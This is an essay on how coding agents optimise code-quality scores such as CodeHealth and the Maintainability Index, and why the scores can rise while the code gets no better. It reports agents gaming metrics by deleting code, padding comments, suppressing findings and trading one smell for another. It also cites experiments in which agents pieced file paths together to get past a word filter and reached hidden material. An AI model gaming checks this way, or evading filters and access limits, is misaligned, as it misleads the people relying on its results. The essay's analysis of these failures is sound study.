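Suppose a team finds a score that has reliably predicted maintenance effort. In its existing code, each extra point is associated with three hours less work per change. Careful programmers wrote the high-scoring files. They kept functions short, chose clear names and kept related code together, but only the short functions affect the score. Suppose short functions account for one of the three hours saved, and the programmers' other habits account for the other two. An agent then raises the score by two points just by shortening functions. Based on the old data, the team would expect to save six hours per change, but it saves only two because the agent changed nothing else.

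The old data in this example correctly describes how files differ when different people write them, but the agent has changed one feature of one file. The 124% difference in time that *Code Red* reports is also a difference between files. Raising a file from the bad group to the good one might recover all of that time if the structure that CodeHealth measures is what slows people down. Otherwise, it might recover only a small part. A study of existing files can't show which would happen, however large it is.

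Optimisation can also produce code that is rare in the data. In ordinary repositories, a file without security warnings almost always works, because somebody would have noticed if it didn't. PromSec keeps revising a program until an analyser finds no more vulnerabilities in it. Of the three methods that Tessa and colleagues tested, PromSec had the highest share of outputs that CodeQL classed as secure and also the highest share that did not work. The researchers suggest that it removed warnings by deleting or simplifying the code that caused them. The three methods used different models, so the comparison doesn't prove that repeated revision caused these results, but deleting code is an easy way to remove warnings.

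### Criteria for choosing

Every measure discussed here has weaknesses, so choosing one means deciding which weaknesses a team can accept. Five questions help with that decision, and a team can answer most of them in a day or two using its own code.

1. Does the score predict an outcome that the scoring tool did not produce? The team can take the last hundred bug fixes, compute the score of each file as it stood beforehand, and see whether the fixes cluster in the low-scoring files.
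2. Does it beat a line count? If sorting the files by length picks out the troublesome ones equally well, the score is fine for finding them but has no claim to be a target.
3. Does it fall when someone makes the code worse? *Back to the Future* (2026) tests readability measures this way, by deliberately making code less readable and checking whether the predicted readability drops. A team can replace good names with bad ones, copy a block instead of reusing it, or swap an error for a silent default. Every kind of damage that leaves the score unchanged is one that an agent could do without any warning from the score.
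4. Does it stay put when someone makes a useless change? Cutting a function in half at an arbitrary line should not earn points. If it does, an agent will probably find that out too.
5. Who did the validation, and on what? Results from commercial Java systems may not carry over to a small Python service, and a vendor's own study is a reason to run the first check rather than to skip it.

The answers also help determine how to use the measure. A developer can still use a score that passes the first question but fails the fourth to decide where to look. A team might also use it as a gate with a loose threshold, as curl does with complexity. It should not be a score that an agent tries to raise until the budget runs out, and it is even less suitable as a training reward.

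## How a score rises while the code stays as hard to change

A team can choose its measure well and still end up with a high score on code that is no easier to change. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In the paper's set-up, someone has a goal but can act only on a proxy for it, so they accept whatever scores above a threshold. For a software team, the goal is code that is easy to change, the proxy is the score, and the threshold may be a quality gate. The four forms often occur together, but a remedy for one may do nothing about another, so it is useful to tell them apart.

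### Keeping the best of many versions

An agent may write several versions of a file and keep the one with the highest score. A version can score well because it is good or because the measure errs in its favour, so picking the highest score selects for both. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect regressional Goodhart, and model the score as quality plus a random error that follows a normal distribution (a bell curve).

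If quality is also normally distributed and the error is independent of it, then on average

```
quality above average = score above average × q² / (q² + e²)
```

where q and e are the standard deviations of quality and error, meaning how widely each one spreads. With equal spreads the fraction is one half, so a file that scores 2 points above average is probably about 1 point better than average. If the error spreads twice as widely as quality, the fraction is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, and the same score implies an improvement of only 0.4.

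The gap between score and quality grows with the number of attempts. The best of fifty independent draws from a bell curve lies about 2.25 standard deviations above the average. If quality and error each have a spread of one point, the winning version will score about 3.2 points above average and be about 1.6 points better. With the noisier measure, whose error has a spread of two points, the winner will score higher, about 5.0 points above average, but be only 1.0 point better.

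In this model, extra attempts still help, because the winner's expected quality keeps rising, though more slowly than its score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of goal-directed agents, says this form seems the easiest to beat, because anyone who knows how noisy the score is can discount it accordingly. The discount gives the team a more accurate estimate but doesn't help it choose a better version. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

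The bell curve is an optimistic assumption because it makes very large errors extremely rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and error with other distributions. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are fairly common, and the correlation between score and goal becomes negative among the highest scores. Code measures may well have errors like this. Most edits raise the score roughly as much as they improve the code, but a few, such as emptying a file, can add dozens of points without improving it. A long enough search will find those edits and rank them first.

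### Leaving the range that people observed

A team may find that, among its functions of 20 to 200 lines, the shorter ones are easier to change. If it then tells an agent to make functions as short as possible, the agent may cut them to two lines each, and a reader then spends most of her time jumping between definitions. This is extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes the code outside the range where the relation held, in this case 20 to 200 lines.

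Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways a measure can become misleading at extreme values. Sometimes the team has fitted too simple a model, such as a straight line to a curve, and the error was too small to notice until the agent went further along the curve. In other cases, the relation itself changes at some point, as in their example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. Test coverage may behave like this. Up to perhaps 90%, people raise it by testing features. The remaining lines often handle rare errors that are hard to trigger, and an agent told to reach 100% may write tests that execute those lines without checking anything.

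*Embedded Agency* describes this form as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the change can be sudden. It also notes that typical outputs avoid the problem. That is an argument for setting a threshold within the range of ordinary good code and letting the agent stop there.

### Changing the measurement directly

An agent that shortens functions without adopting careful programmers' other habits gets only part of the benefit expected from the old data. This is causal Goodhart, in which acting on the code breaks the link between the score and the goal. Comments are a purer case, because careful programmers may write more of them, but an agent can add them to a badly structured file without changing the structure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language model training, describes a similar case. Informative answers tend to be longer, so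 a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

A metric can also stop tracking design when the two are linked only through an intermediate step. Well-designed code is easier to test, so people write more tests for it, and coverage goes up. An agent that writes the tests itself raises coverage just as effectively on badly designed code, so coverage no longer indicates how well the code is designed.

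Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this form of failure can occur without any mistake or uncertainty about the original relation. A team could know exactly how comments and quality were related in its old code, and that relation could still break down as soon as an agent started adding comments. More data of the old kind would not help, though it would help with an extremal failure caused by too few observations.

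### An optimiser with a different goal

In the adversarial form, a second party has a goal that differs from the team's. Manheim and Garrabrant name one version after a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. A company that paid developers for each warning they fixed would invite the same response, since developers could write code that triggers warnings and then fix it.

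The same edit can count as causal or adversarial, depending on who makes it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher changes test scores. This is causal if the teacher is the one who wants to know how much the students have learned, and adversarial if someone else relies on the scores. A developer who pads her own file with comments to get under her own limit is a causal case, because she misleads only herself. If an agent pads the file for her, the case is adversarial, because its instructions have made a clean report its goal.

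This form is harder to deal with because the second party can respond to countermeasures. If a team stops counting comments, a developer who was fooling herself won't look for another trick, but an agent instructed to raise the score will look for another edit that works. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says its experiments probably did not capture adversarial effects, because the models of 2022 were not powerful enough to carry out such strategies. In the 2026 experiments of Chapados and colleagues, agents routinely assembled file paths from pieces to get past a filter that blocked certain words in them. The researchers excluded 28 runs in which two of the models had gained access to hidden material or to finished library code.

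### Splitting a function under the erosion index

The erosion index shows how a reasonable formula can reward an edit that may or may not help. Chapados and colleagues adapted it from SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs. Each function gets a weight equal to its cyclomatic complexity, c, times the square root of its number of lines, n, without blank lines and comments. The index is the share of the total weight that belongs to functions with a complexity above a threshold, here 10:

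```
           sum of c × √n over functions with c > 10
erosion = ------------------------------------------
           sum of c × √n over all functions
```

For example, suppose a program has three functions. The large one has complexity 16 and 64 lines, so its weight is 16 × √64 = 128. The two small ones each have complexity 4 and 16 lines, so each has a weight of 4 × √16 = 16. Only the large function is above the threshold, so the index is 128 / (128 + 16 + 16) = 0.80.

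An agent splits the large function and its 15 decisions into a caller with 3 decisions and three helpers with 4 each. Complexity is one more than the number of decisions, so the caller has complexity 4 and each helper has complexity 5. No function exceeds 10 any more, so the index is zero, the best possible value. The program still makes all the same decisions, and its total complexity has risen by three because each new function adds one to the sum.

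The agent could also have brought the index to zero with a much smaller edit, by moving six decisions into a single helper. The old function would then have complexity 10 and the helper 7. The agent can even lower the index without changing the large function. Ten more functions like the two small ones would add 160 to the total weight and halve the index to 0.40, whether or not the program needed them. Ordinary growth dilutes the index somewhat too, so it is awkward to compare between programs of different sizes.

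### When splitting helps

The claim that a split only moves the branching around is true of the computer's work but not always of the reader's. Suppose the large function reads supplier invoices. These are two helpers that an agent might extract from it:

```python
def parse_supplier_date(text):
    ...

def read_invoice_part_2(row, result, seen_header, skip_tax, rates):
    ...
```

A reader can tell what `parse_supplier_date` does from its name. Its only input is a piece of text, so she can test it with a list of sample dates, without building an invoice. When a supplier changes its date format, she knows where to look and doesn't need to open the other functions. The function's four decisions still exist, but she no longer has to think about them while working on tax.

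Splitting a function can greatly reduce the number of combinations a reader has to consider. If 15 two-way decisions follow one another in a single function, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations. If three of those decisions stay in the caller and four move to each of three helpers, the caller has 8 combinations and each helper has 16, which makes 56 altogether. This lower count applies, and the split is an improvement, only if a reader can consider each function separately.

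`read_invoice_part_2` does not meet it. Its behaviour depends on five values that the caller has prepared, and it probably changes `result` for whatever runs next. To understand it, she has to read the caller and remember what each flag meant there. All the combinations are still possible, and she now has to follow them across several places. The helper's complexity is still as low as that of `parse_supplier_date`, and both ways of splitting the function give the same erosion index.

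The objection curl's readers raised to splitting functions is partly valid even for good helpers. A helper used in only one place saves no duplication, and a long function that does ten simple things in order can be easier to follow than ten functions whose order the reader has to reconstruct. The case for splitting is strongest when the extracted part has a meaning of its own, so that a reader can usually skip it.

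Agents can make the better kind of split. Chapados and colleagues reviewed the 20 largest reductions of the index in two models' runs and judged that 17 divided the code into named, testable concepts. This is encouraging, but they did the judging themselves and call the review illustrative. Their messages had asked for clearly named helpers as well as low complexity, so an agent given only a limit of 10 might do worse. The researchers also recalculated the index as if every single-use function were still inside its caller, and most of the reduction disappeared for three of the four models. That calculation cannot identify gaming, however, because it undoes helpful splits as well as pointless ones.

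An agent can also reduce complexity without splitting the function. It can replace fifteen conditions with a table that lists a parser for each supplier, which removes the branches from the function. This is usually clearer when the conditions all check the same thing, such as which supplier it is. When they check different things, a table of small anonymous functions may hide the logic from the complexity count without making it simpler.

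### The Maintainability Index and its comments

The Maintainability Index is easier to fool than the erosion index, because one of its terms rewards text that does nothing. Paul Oman and Jack Hagemeister proposed the index in 1992. *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (2024), which compares maintainability measures with human judgements, recounts that its constants came from large projects at Hewlett-Packard. Radon's *Introduction to Code Metrics*, the documentation of a measurement tool for Python, gives this version:

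```
MI = max(0, 100 × (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L + 50 sin √(2.4 C)) / 171)
```

G is the total cyclomatic complexity and L is the number of source lines. V is the Halstead volume, which multiplies the total number of operators and operands by the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct ones. C is the percentage of comment lines, converted to radians as if it were an angle in degrees. A higher score is better.

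For a file with 100 source lines, a complexity of 10, a volume of 1,000 and no comments, the terms sum to 171 − 35.9 − 2.3 − 74.6 = 58.2, and the index is 34.0. The table shows how the index changes when an agent adds comment lines and changes nothing else.

| Comment lines added | Share of comments | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 34.0 |
| 1 | 1% | 39.9 |
| 11 | 10% | 51.6 |
| 25 | 20% | 57.2 |
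| 143 | 59% | 63.3 |

One comment adds six points to the index. Removing every decision from the file, so that its complexity fell from 10 to 1, would add 1.2 points through G. The index peaks at about 59% comments and then falls slightly. The formula ignores what the comments contain, so 25 repetitions of "more code below" would add the same 23 points as 25 useful explanations. Radon also converts the index into a letter grade, giving an A to scores above 19 and a B to scores above 9 and up to 19. A file of this length with no comments and an index of 14 would go from B to A with one comment.

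Something similar shows up in real data. *code_transformed* (2025), a study of how language models influence code, reports averages for two sets of Python programs associated with a Qwen model. One set had a complexity of 6.27, and 22% of its lines were comments. The other was shorter, with a complexity of 2.64 and 6% comments. The more complex set got the better index, 77.3 against 66.2. Applied to these averages without its comment term, the formula above gives about 55 for the complex set and 57 for the simpler one, so the comments account for the difference in ranking.

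The comment term has long had critics. *Benefits of Applying Software Design Patterns to Backend Rust Applications* (2026) notes that comments may be disabled code or standard licence headers, and that a later revision of the index therefore counted only useful ones. When Microsoft built the index into Visual Studio in 2011, it left comments out altogether. Without the term, adding comments no longer raises the score, but the rest of the formula is still not a good predictor of maintainability. The Rust paper also cites a case study in which simple measures of size correlated better with maintainability than the index did. In *Think Twice Before Using the "Maintainability Index"* (2014), Arie van Deursen calls the index problematic despite its wide adoption. Radon's documentation describes it as "very experimental" and advises readers to take it less seriously than the other measures.

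### Why an empty file gets full marks

The maintainability index formula starts from 171, mostly subtracts, and rescales the result so that 171 becomes 100. The subtractions grow with the amount of code, so a shorter file scores higher. A two-line function that adds two numbers has an index of about 89 without any comments. As the code shrinks further, the subtractions approach zero and the index approaches 100.

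The formula is undefined for an empty file because zero has no logarithm. Radon's developers chose to return a perfect 100 in this case, which continues the formula's trend. That does no harm on a dashboard, where nobody would mistake an empty file for good design, but it does a great deal of harm in a loop that keeps the highest-scoring version. kimun, another measurement tool with a closely related formula, returns no score for a file without code, which is safer when a program will act on the result.

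Kadam lists deleting code, which produced a perfect maintainability score, among the documented cases of gaming an analyser. Islam and colleagues rightly discarded from their experiment the iterations in which their models had removed the code. In an automated loop without such a check, those iterations would have looked the most successful.

### Other routes to a better score

Splitting and commenting depend on particular formulas. Agents can use other routes with almost any measure, and the routes differ in what they exploit.

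An agent can fix a problem the analyser reports by introducing one it doesn't detect. It might shorten an overlong function by passing seven values to a helper, which then has an overlong parameter list. If the tool checks parameter lists too, the agent might pack the values into one vaguely named object. Agents working with CodeHealth sometimes trade one code smell for another in this way. In experiments on SlopCodeBench by Chapados and colleagues, agents given only coverage reports wrote code with a higher erosion index than agents given a plain reminder. The difference was clear for three of the four models.

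*Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Fixing Maintainability Issues in Real-World Projects* (2025) used a stricter standard, counting a fix as successful only if the original SonarQube issue was gone, the project built, and the new code contained no new maintainability issues. Most of the models' attempts at 127 issues introduced errors or new issues. Even this standard covers only new problems that SonarQube can report. Kadam found that only 70 of 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code measured any aspect of quality other than the one the technique targeted, so most of the studies would have missed a technique that improved one aspect while making another worse.

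**Most quality measures count problems and give no credit for useful behaviour.** Deleting a feature removes its warnings, branches and lines, and nothing in the score offsets the loss. Even removing a single input check improves a complexity score, because the check contains at least one decision. Kadam cites a study in which models repeatedly revised code, and adding a static-analysis gate raised the rate of latent degradation from 12.5% to 20.8%. The analyser's rules did not detect the removal of defensive logic.

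Models with no score to improve more often delete too little code than too much. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026) reports that they leave in code that a change was meant to remove, and that existing tests rarely catch this. Adding deletion examples amounting to 0.7% of the tokens in one small model's code training made the problem noticeably less common. A large deletion is therefore more suspicious when the agent has a score to improve, although some of the code that models leave behind should be removed.

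Tests are the obvious way to protect behaviour, but agents already break it often by accident. In the long maintenance tasks that Chen and colleagues set, most of the 20 models had a zero-regression rate below 0.25, meaning that they finished fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a test that had passed before. Only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, exceeded 0.5. A loop that rewards smaller and simpler code adds an incentive to remove behaviour that agents already have difficulty preserving.

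**The analyser's settings.** An agent can improve the score by suppressing a finding, raising a limit or moving code to a place that the analyser skips. Chapados and colleagues leave the test suite out of the erosion index, for example, so an agent could keep a complicated function from counting by moving it into a test folder and having the main program import it from there. These edits don't appear to improve the code, and they are easy to find because the suppression comment, the setting or the move appears in the list of changes.

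**Surface features of the text.** Cosmetic edits change how code looks but not its structure. In *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation*, SonarQube reported more code smells after researchers removed the comments from a set of Java classes. SonarQube has rules that require documentation on public methods and an explanation in empty blocks. Language models that rated the same classes lowered their scores in 38 cases and raised them in nine. Some of the comments were probably useful, in which case the lower scores were deserved. But an agent can satisfy the documentation rule with a useless comment, such as "Gets the name" above a method called `getName`.

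Models also tend to make unnecessary edits. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026), a language model repeatedly refactored code for readability. The first rounds removed comments and renamed things, and later rounds changed less, but the changes never stopped completely, even on code that already followed best practice. These edits waste reviewers' time. They also give an agent optimising a noisy score a steady supply of neutral edits, from which it can keep the ones that happen to raise the score.

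### Search-based refactoring

Software researchers were optimising code against quality measures long before language models could write code. In search-based refactoring, a program applies a refactoring, such as moving a method to another class, then calculates one or more design metrics and keeps the change if they improve. It repeats this many thousands of times. In their 2004 paper *Metrics Are Fitness Functions Too*, Mark Harman and John Clark argued that software metrics could serve as fitness functions, the scores that search algorithms try to raise.

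The searches raised the metrics, which made it possible to see how well the metrics agreed. *Experimental Assessment of Software Metrics Using Automated Refactoring* (2012), by Mel Ó Cinnéide and colleagues, compared five measures of cohesion, which is how closely the parts of a class belong together. The study applied more than 3,000 automated refactorings to eight Java systems. The five measures were all supposed to capture the same property, but they disagreed in 55% of cases. A search that improved a design according to one measure could easily make it worse according to another, so what counted as a better design depended largely on the choice of metric.

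Chris Simons and colleagues surveyed software professionals for *Search-Based Refactoring: Metrics Are Not Enough* (2015) and found little or no correlation between commonly used metrics and the engineers' opinions of the code. They recommended keeping a person involved in the search.

Coding agents can take into account what code is for, which these older search programs could not. An agent can give an extracted class a sensible name or recognise that two methods belong together because both deal with tax. But an agent can also make any edit, including deleting a feature, writing an empty comment or suppressing a warning. The older programs could not do these things because they chose only from a fixed list of refactorings, which their designers had selected to preserve behaviour.

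Newer systems combine the two approaches. AlphaEvolve and its open-source successors use a language model to propose variants of a program, then keep those that an automatic evaluator scores highest. Kadam notes that these systems inherit the weaknesses of their evaluators, so one guided by running time, for example, will also reward noise in the timing. None of the studies of such systems in his review measured whether the evolved code was readable or maintainable.

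## Refactoring with a CodeHealth score in the loop

Hagatulah and colleagues tested what happens when a coding agent, rather than a search program, tries to raise a metric. They had the agent refactor each of 24,620 programs twice, once with CodeHealth reports and once without, to compare the two versions.

### The paired experiment

The programs are solutions to programming contests, with 9,825 in C++, 9,795 in Java and 5,000 in Python. Each is a single file, typically 100 to 170 lines long, and comes with test inputs and expected outputs that the agent never saw. The agent ran in gptme, an open-source harness, on Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight model that fits on one graphics processor.

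In both conditions, the agent had to make the file more maintainable without changing its behaviour, and to continue until it found no more problems. In the unguided runs, it looked for problems by reading the code. In the guided runs, it requested a CodeHealth report before its first edit and after each rewrite. The guided prompt also required it to follow the CodeHealth metric "strictly" and to change only what was needed to fix the reported issues. "Guidance" therefore combines the tool, the changed instructions and the outside feedback. The experiment can't show whether reports from a different analyser would have worked equally well.

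Hagatulah and colleagues call a refactoring effective if the program compiles, passes all its tests and scores higher than before, by any amount. The table shows each outcome first without guidance, then with it.

| Outcome | C++ | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score improved | 30.6% → 69.6% | 46.9% → 81.8% | 43.0% → 77.2% |
| All tests passed | 62.1% → 59.8% | 77.2% → 68.6% | 82.4% → 78.7% |
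| Effective refactoring | 17.6% → 42.8% | 33.6% → 54.8% | 34.4% → 60.3% |
| Mean tokens per run | 40,000 → 214,000 | 37,000 → 198,000 | 54,000 → 162,000 |

Guidance raised the share of runs that improved the score by 34 to 39 percentage points and the share of effective refactorings by 21 to 26. The pass rate fell by 2.3 to 8.6 points. On average, a file refactored with guidance scored 0.55 CodeHealth points higher than the same file refactored without guidance in C++ and Java, and 0.38 higher in Python.

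Some runs raised the CodeHealth score but produced code that failed the tests or didn't compile, and a team that accepted every file with a better score would have accepted them. Subtracting the effective refactorings from all the runs that raised the score gives the share of these failures. With guidance, they made up 27% of runs in C++ and Java and 17% in Python, about twice the unguided shares.

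Some of the lost correctness came from tool crashes rather than the agent's edits. CodeScene's tool server crashed in 674 guided runs before the agent had finished refactoring, and the researchers counted these runs as failures. C++ had 575 of the crashes. Excluding them would raise the guided C++ pass rate to about 63.5%, slightly above the unguided rate, but the crashes were more common on larger files, which may have been harder anyway. Java had only 92 crashes, so they don't explain most of its 8.6-point drop.

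The kind of failure changed too. Programs that compiled and ran but gave a wrong answer rose from 15.2% to 20.0% of all runs in C++, from 12.6% to 19.1% in Java and from 12.1% to 15.5% in Python. These are the failures a team with thin tests is most likely to miss, because nothing crashes. Agents would presumably have caught many of the failures by compiling their code and running tests, but they seldom tried to in the sessions the researchers read. One agent ran its program on a made-up input, hit an error in its own test set-up and settled for a syntax check.

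Guided runs used three to five times as many tokens, nearly all of them input, because the harness resends the growing conversation at every turn. Guided runs also succeeded more often, so token use per effective refactoring rose less, by a factor of 2.0 in C++, 3.2 in Java and 1.7 in Python.

### From renaming to extracting

For Java and Python, Hagatulah and colleagues also used RefactoringMiner to count the agent's edits by type. Variable renames fell from 41% of edits without guidance to 16% with it in Java, and from 57% to 36% in Python. Extract Method, which moves part of a function into a new one, rose from 6% to 45% in Java and from 5% to 24% in Python.

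These shares exaggerate the growth in extraction, because guided runs made about half as many operations in total. The agent extracted about 1.1 methods per Java file without guidance and 3.6 with it. In Python, the figures were about 0.7 and 1.9. That is still a large change, and the guided edits were smaller overall. The median Java run changed 103 lines with guidance and 139 without.

Meanwhile, variable renames in Java fell from roughly 71,000 to 12,000. The paper treats renaming as cosmetic and warns that it creates an illusion of maintenance. That seems too harsh for contest code, where variables often have one-letter names. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which developers found defects faster when names were appropriate, and notes that renaming rarely affects the smells CodeScene detects. An agent told to strictly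 follow CodeHealth has no reason to fix a bad name, so some of the renaming that guidance displaced may have been useful.

### Traded smells

The extra extraction removed most of the overlong functions. It also created smells of other kinds, most visibly in Java:

| Smell in the Java files | Before | After, unguided | After, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Method | 2,018 | 925 | 78 |
| Complex Method | 11,414 | 10,462 | 5,876 |
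| Deep, Nested Complexity | 5,635 | 4,883 | 2,410 |
| Excess Arguments | 1,080 | 2,823 | 4,825 |
| Primitive Obsession | 2,274 | 3,398 | 6,078 |
| Constructor Over-Injection | 23 | 28 | 198 |

Both halves of the table have the same cause. Inside one long method, every line can use the same local variables. When the agent moves some of those lines into a new method, it has to pass in the values they need, and CodeScene reports Excess Arguments for any function with more than four arguments. If three helpers each need the same six values, one Large Method becomes three cases of Excess Arguments. Constructor Over-Injection is the same problem in constructors, where the limit is five. A programmer would often group the six values into a small type, which makes the helpers shorter to call and easier to understand, but the agent usually passed them one by one.

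Even without a report to guide it, the agent raised the number of Excess Arguments cases in Java from 1,080 to 2,823. That is about one new case for every six extracted methods, compared with one for every nine with guidance. In Python, the guided agent added slightly more cases per extraction than the unguided one. The totals were therefore higher with guidance mainly because the agent extracted far more methods.

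Other trade-offs depended on the language. In C++, Code Duplication grew from 2,253 cases to 3,614 with guidance but hardly grew without it. In Python, it grew from 290 cases to 519 with guidance and to 705 without it.

CodeHealth already penalises all these smells, so the rise in the average score means that, by CodeScene's weights, the agent removed more harm than it added. A reader who minds a six-argument helper more than a 90-line method might disagree, but nobody in the experiment asked readers for their view. The new smells also appeared in the agent's next report, and its instructions were to fix them, so many remained because the agent stopped early or failed to remove them. Hagatulah and colleagues suggest that tools should warn about the smells an edit is likely to introduce, as well as listing those already present.

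### Break-even scores

Guidance helped most on files that were already in fairly good shape. To find where it stopped helping, the researchers fitted a logistic regression for each language, which predicts the log-odds of an effective refactoring (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure):

```
log-odds = a + b × score + guided × (c + d × score)
```

Here `score` is the file's CodeHealth before the run, and `guided` is 1 for a guided run and 0 otherwise. Guidance makes no difference when c + d × score is zero, at a score of −c/d. For C++, c is −2.229 and d is 0.455, so that score is 4.9. It is 5.9 for Java and 7.1 for Python. Guidance raises the predicted chance of an effective refactoring above these scores and lowers it below them. For a C++ file that starts at 9, guidance raises the chance from 11% to about 45%. For one that starts at 3, guidance lowers it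 from 53% to 32%.

The unguided agent did well on low-scoring files partly because their scores were easy to raise. In the researchers' model, an unguided run raises the score of a C++ file that starts at 3 about 82% of the time, compared with 18% for one that starts at 9. Its lighter edits still broke many programs, but the guided agent split up the same tangled functions and more often changed their behaviour. When the refactored code passed the tests, though, the guided agent had improved it more. Among C++ files below the break-even score, the median gain in working programs was 3.29 points with guidance and 1.25 without.

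The break-even score of 4.9 counts a rise in CodeHealth as part of success, so guidance is not necessarily safe for every file above it. The paper's appendix gives much higher break-even scores for passing the tests alone: 8.0 for C++, 9.7 for Java and 9.6 for Python. The median file started below that level in every language. For a typical file, guidance therefore slightly lowered the chance of a working program, and it comes out ahead on the combined measure only because it raised CodeHealth much more often. The higher figures are the better guide for a team that has no tests to catch the broken programs.

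Only 479 C++ files, 237 Java files and 10 Python files started with a score below 6, so the lower ends of the curves rest on little data. The server also crashed more often on low-scoring files, affecting 13.1% of guided C++ runs on files that started below 7 and 3.3% of those on files above. Part of the apparent harm to low-scoring C++ files therefore comes from a fault in the tooling. File length is a less likely explanation, since it was almost unrelated to the starting score.

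### Agents that stopped before a perfect score

The researchers read the logs of seven randomly chosen sessions, five of them guided. In two of the guided sessions, the agent stopped with a code smell still on the list, despite instructions to continue.

In one case, a Java file started with a CodeHealth score of 9.68, and the only remaining issue was Primitive Obsession. The agent rewrote the file several times without changing the score, then stopped, writing that the issue was "inherent to the nature of the problem being solved". In the other case, the code was a depth-first search, a standard method of exploring a graph. The agent tried three times to remove a Bumpy Road Ahead smell (several separate blocks of nested conditions in one function). It concluded that the two sections were hard to separate without changing the algorithm, and declared the work complete.

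These are sensible reasons, and a developer might well give them. An agent optimising only for the number could have split the search function at an arbitrary line. But in both cases the explanation came after failed attempts, so it may reflect the model's limits as much as its judgement about the code. A stronger model might have found a way to clear the smell, whether or not that improved the code. The logs show that a stopping rule in a prompt doesn't fully control when an agent stops, but a sample of seven is too small to estimate how often this happens.

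They also show that the score doesn't climb steadily. One Python file dropped from 8.95 to 7.83 after the first structural edit, then rose to 9.24 after the next. If a run ends during such a dip, the file ends up worse than it began. Keeping the highest-scoring working version instead of the last one would avoid that, but it would also favour versions with erroneously high scores.

### Whether the gains are gaming

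The same CodeHealth tool, with the same rules, guided the agent and measured the result. Hagatulah and colleagues acknowledge that this invites gaming and offer three observations in response.

Earlier studies had validated CodeHealth against defects and development time. CodeScene's *Making Legacy Code AI-Ready*, a company blog post, cites this validation in response to the concern that guided refactoring just optimises a number. The studies make CodeHealth a more reasonable target than most scores, but they compared existing files, so they can't show how much defects or development time improve when an agent raises the score by splitting functions.

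In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) had agents review and fix 465 pull requests using three language models. Each extra point of CodeHealth was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens, and the size of the pull request didn't explain this. But the association disappeared once the researchers adjusted for file length. They think agents use more tokens on poor code partly because it sits in longer files, and conclude that refactoring is worthwhile when it changes structure and file size, "not only the score". Extracting methods within a single file doesn't make the file shorter. If they are right, a guided agent could add a point of CodeHealth this way and save few of the tokens associated with that gain.

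According to the reply, RefactoringMiner also found the shift to structural edits. The tool works without CodeHealth, so this is good evidence that the agent restructured the code and didn't get most of its gains by suppressing findings or adding comments. But RefactoringMiner records both `parse_supplier_date` and `read_invoice_part_2` as Extract Method, so it can confirm that a split took place but can't settle the dispute about whether splits help. It also didn't cover the C++ files.

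Finally, the paper reports each smell separately, which reveals the 4,825 cases of Excess Arguments that a single average would have hidden. This is the most useful of the three observations for anyone judging an agent's work, because it shows when one problem that CodeScene counts has been traded for another. However, the list of smells comes from the same analyser as the score, so it misses the same problems, such as a helper with a meaningless name and four arguments.

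These observations make it unlikely that the agent merely gamed the score, but they don't establish that the files became easier to change. The guided runs did slightly worse on the hidden tests, the only outcome in the experiment that was independent of CodeScene and had a clear right answer. The researchers recommend that future studies use different measures to guide the agent and to assess its work.

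### The Claude Code results

A stronger agent seems to avoid most of the loss in correctness. In *CodeHealth as a Prerequisite and Compass for Coding Agents*, Borg reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, removed every smell in 52% of the Python contest files it refactored with access to CodeHealth, compared with 5.7% without it. With CodeHealth, more than 90% of the files reached a healthy state, compared with 24.1% without it, and about 95% still passed their tests.

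That would be a striking improvement on the Qwen results, with large gains in the score and almost no broken behaviour. But Borg's page summarises research and doesn't give the number of guided files or the prompt. It also doesn't break the results down by smell, so readers can't check whether the files that kept some smells had acquired new ones.

*Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* provides the unguided half of the comparison, and it does describe its methods. Borg and colleagues had five medium-sized open models refactor 5,000 Python files, each in a single step and without any score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code, which ran on the same model, refactored 1,000 of them. The table shows how many files passed their tests after refactoring, split by whether CodeHealth rated the original as healthy (9 or above).

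| Model or agent | Healthy files | Unhealthy files |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 96.2% | 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 80.7% | 72.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64.1% | 53.0% |
| GLM-4-32B | 60.1% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.7% | 40.6% |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 46.5% | 37.2% |

All five open models broke unhealthy files significantly more often than healthy ones. The differences for the two Claude set-ups were small enough to be due to chance. CodeHealth was a weak predictor for any single file. Decision trees that combined it with file length and the model's own uncertainty had an AUC between 0.54 and 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. CodeHealth contributed more than length did, but the researchers included only files of 60 to 120 lines, which limited how much length could contribute.

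Claude Code was safe in this study largely because it changed little. It left CodeHealth unchanged in more than 60% of the files that passed, and its summaries mostly describe renaming, reordering and spacing. Sonnet 4.5, prompted directly, refactored much more aggressively. It raised the score and passed the tests in 50% of healthy files and 69% of unhealthy ones, compared with 19% and 25% for Claude Code.

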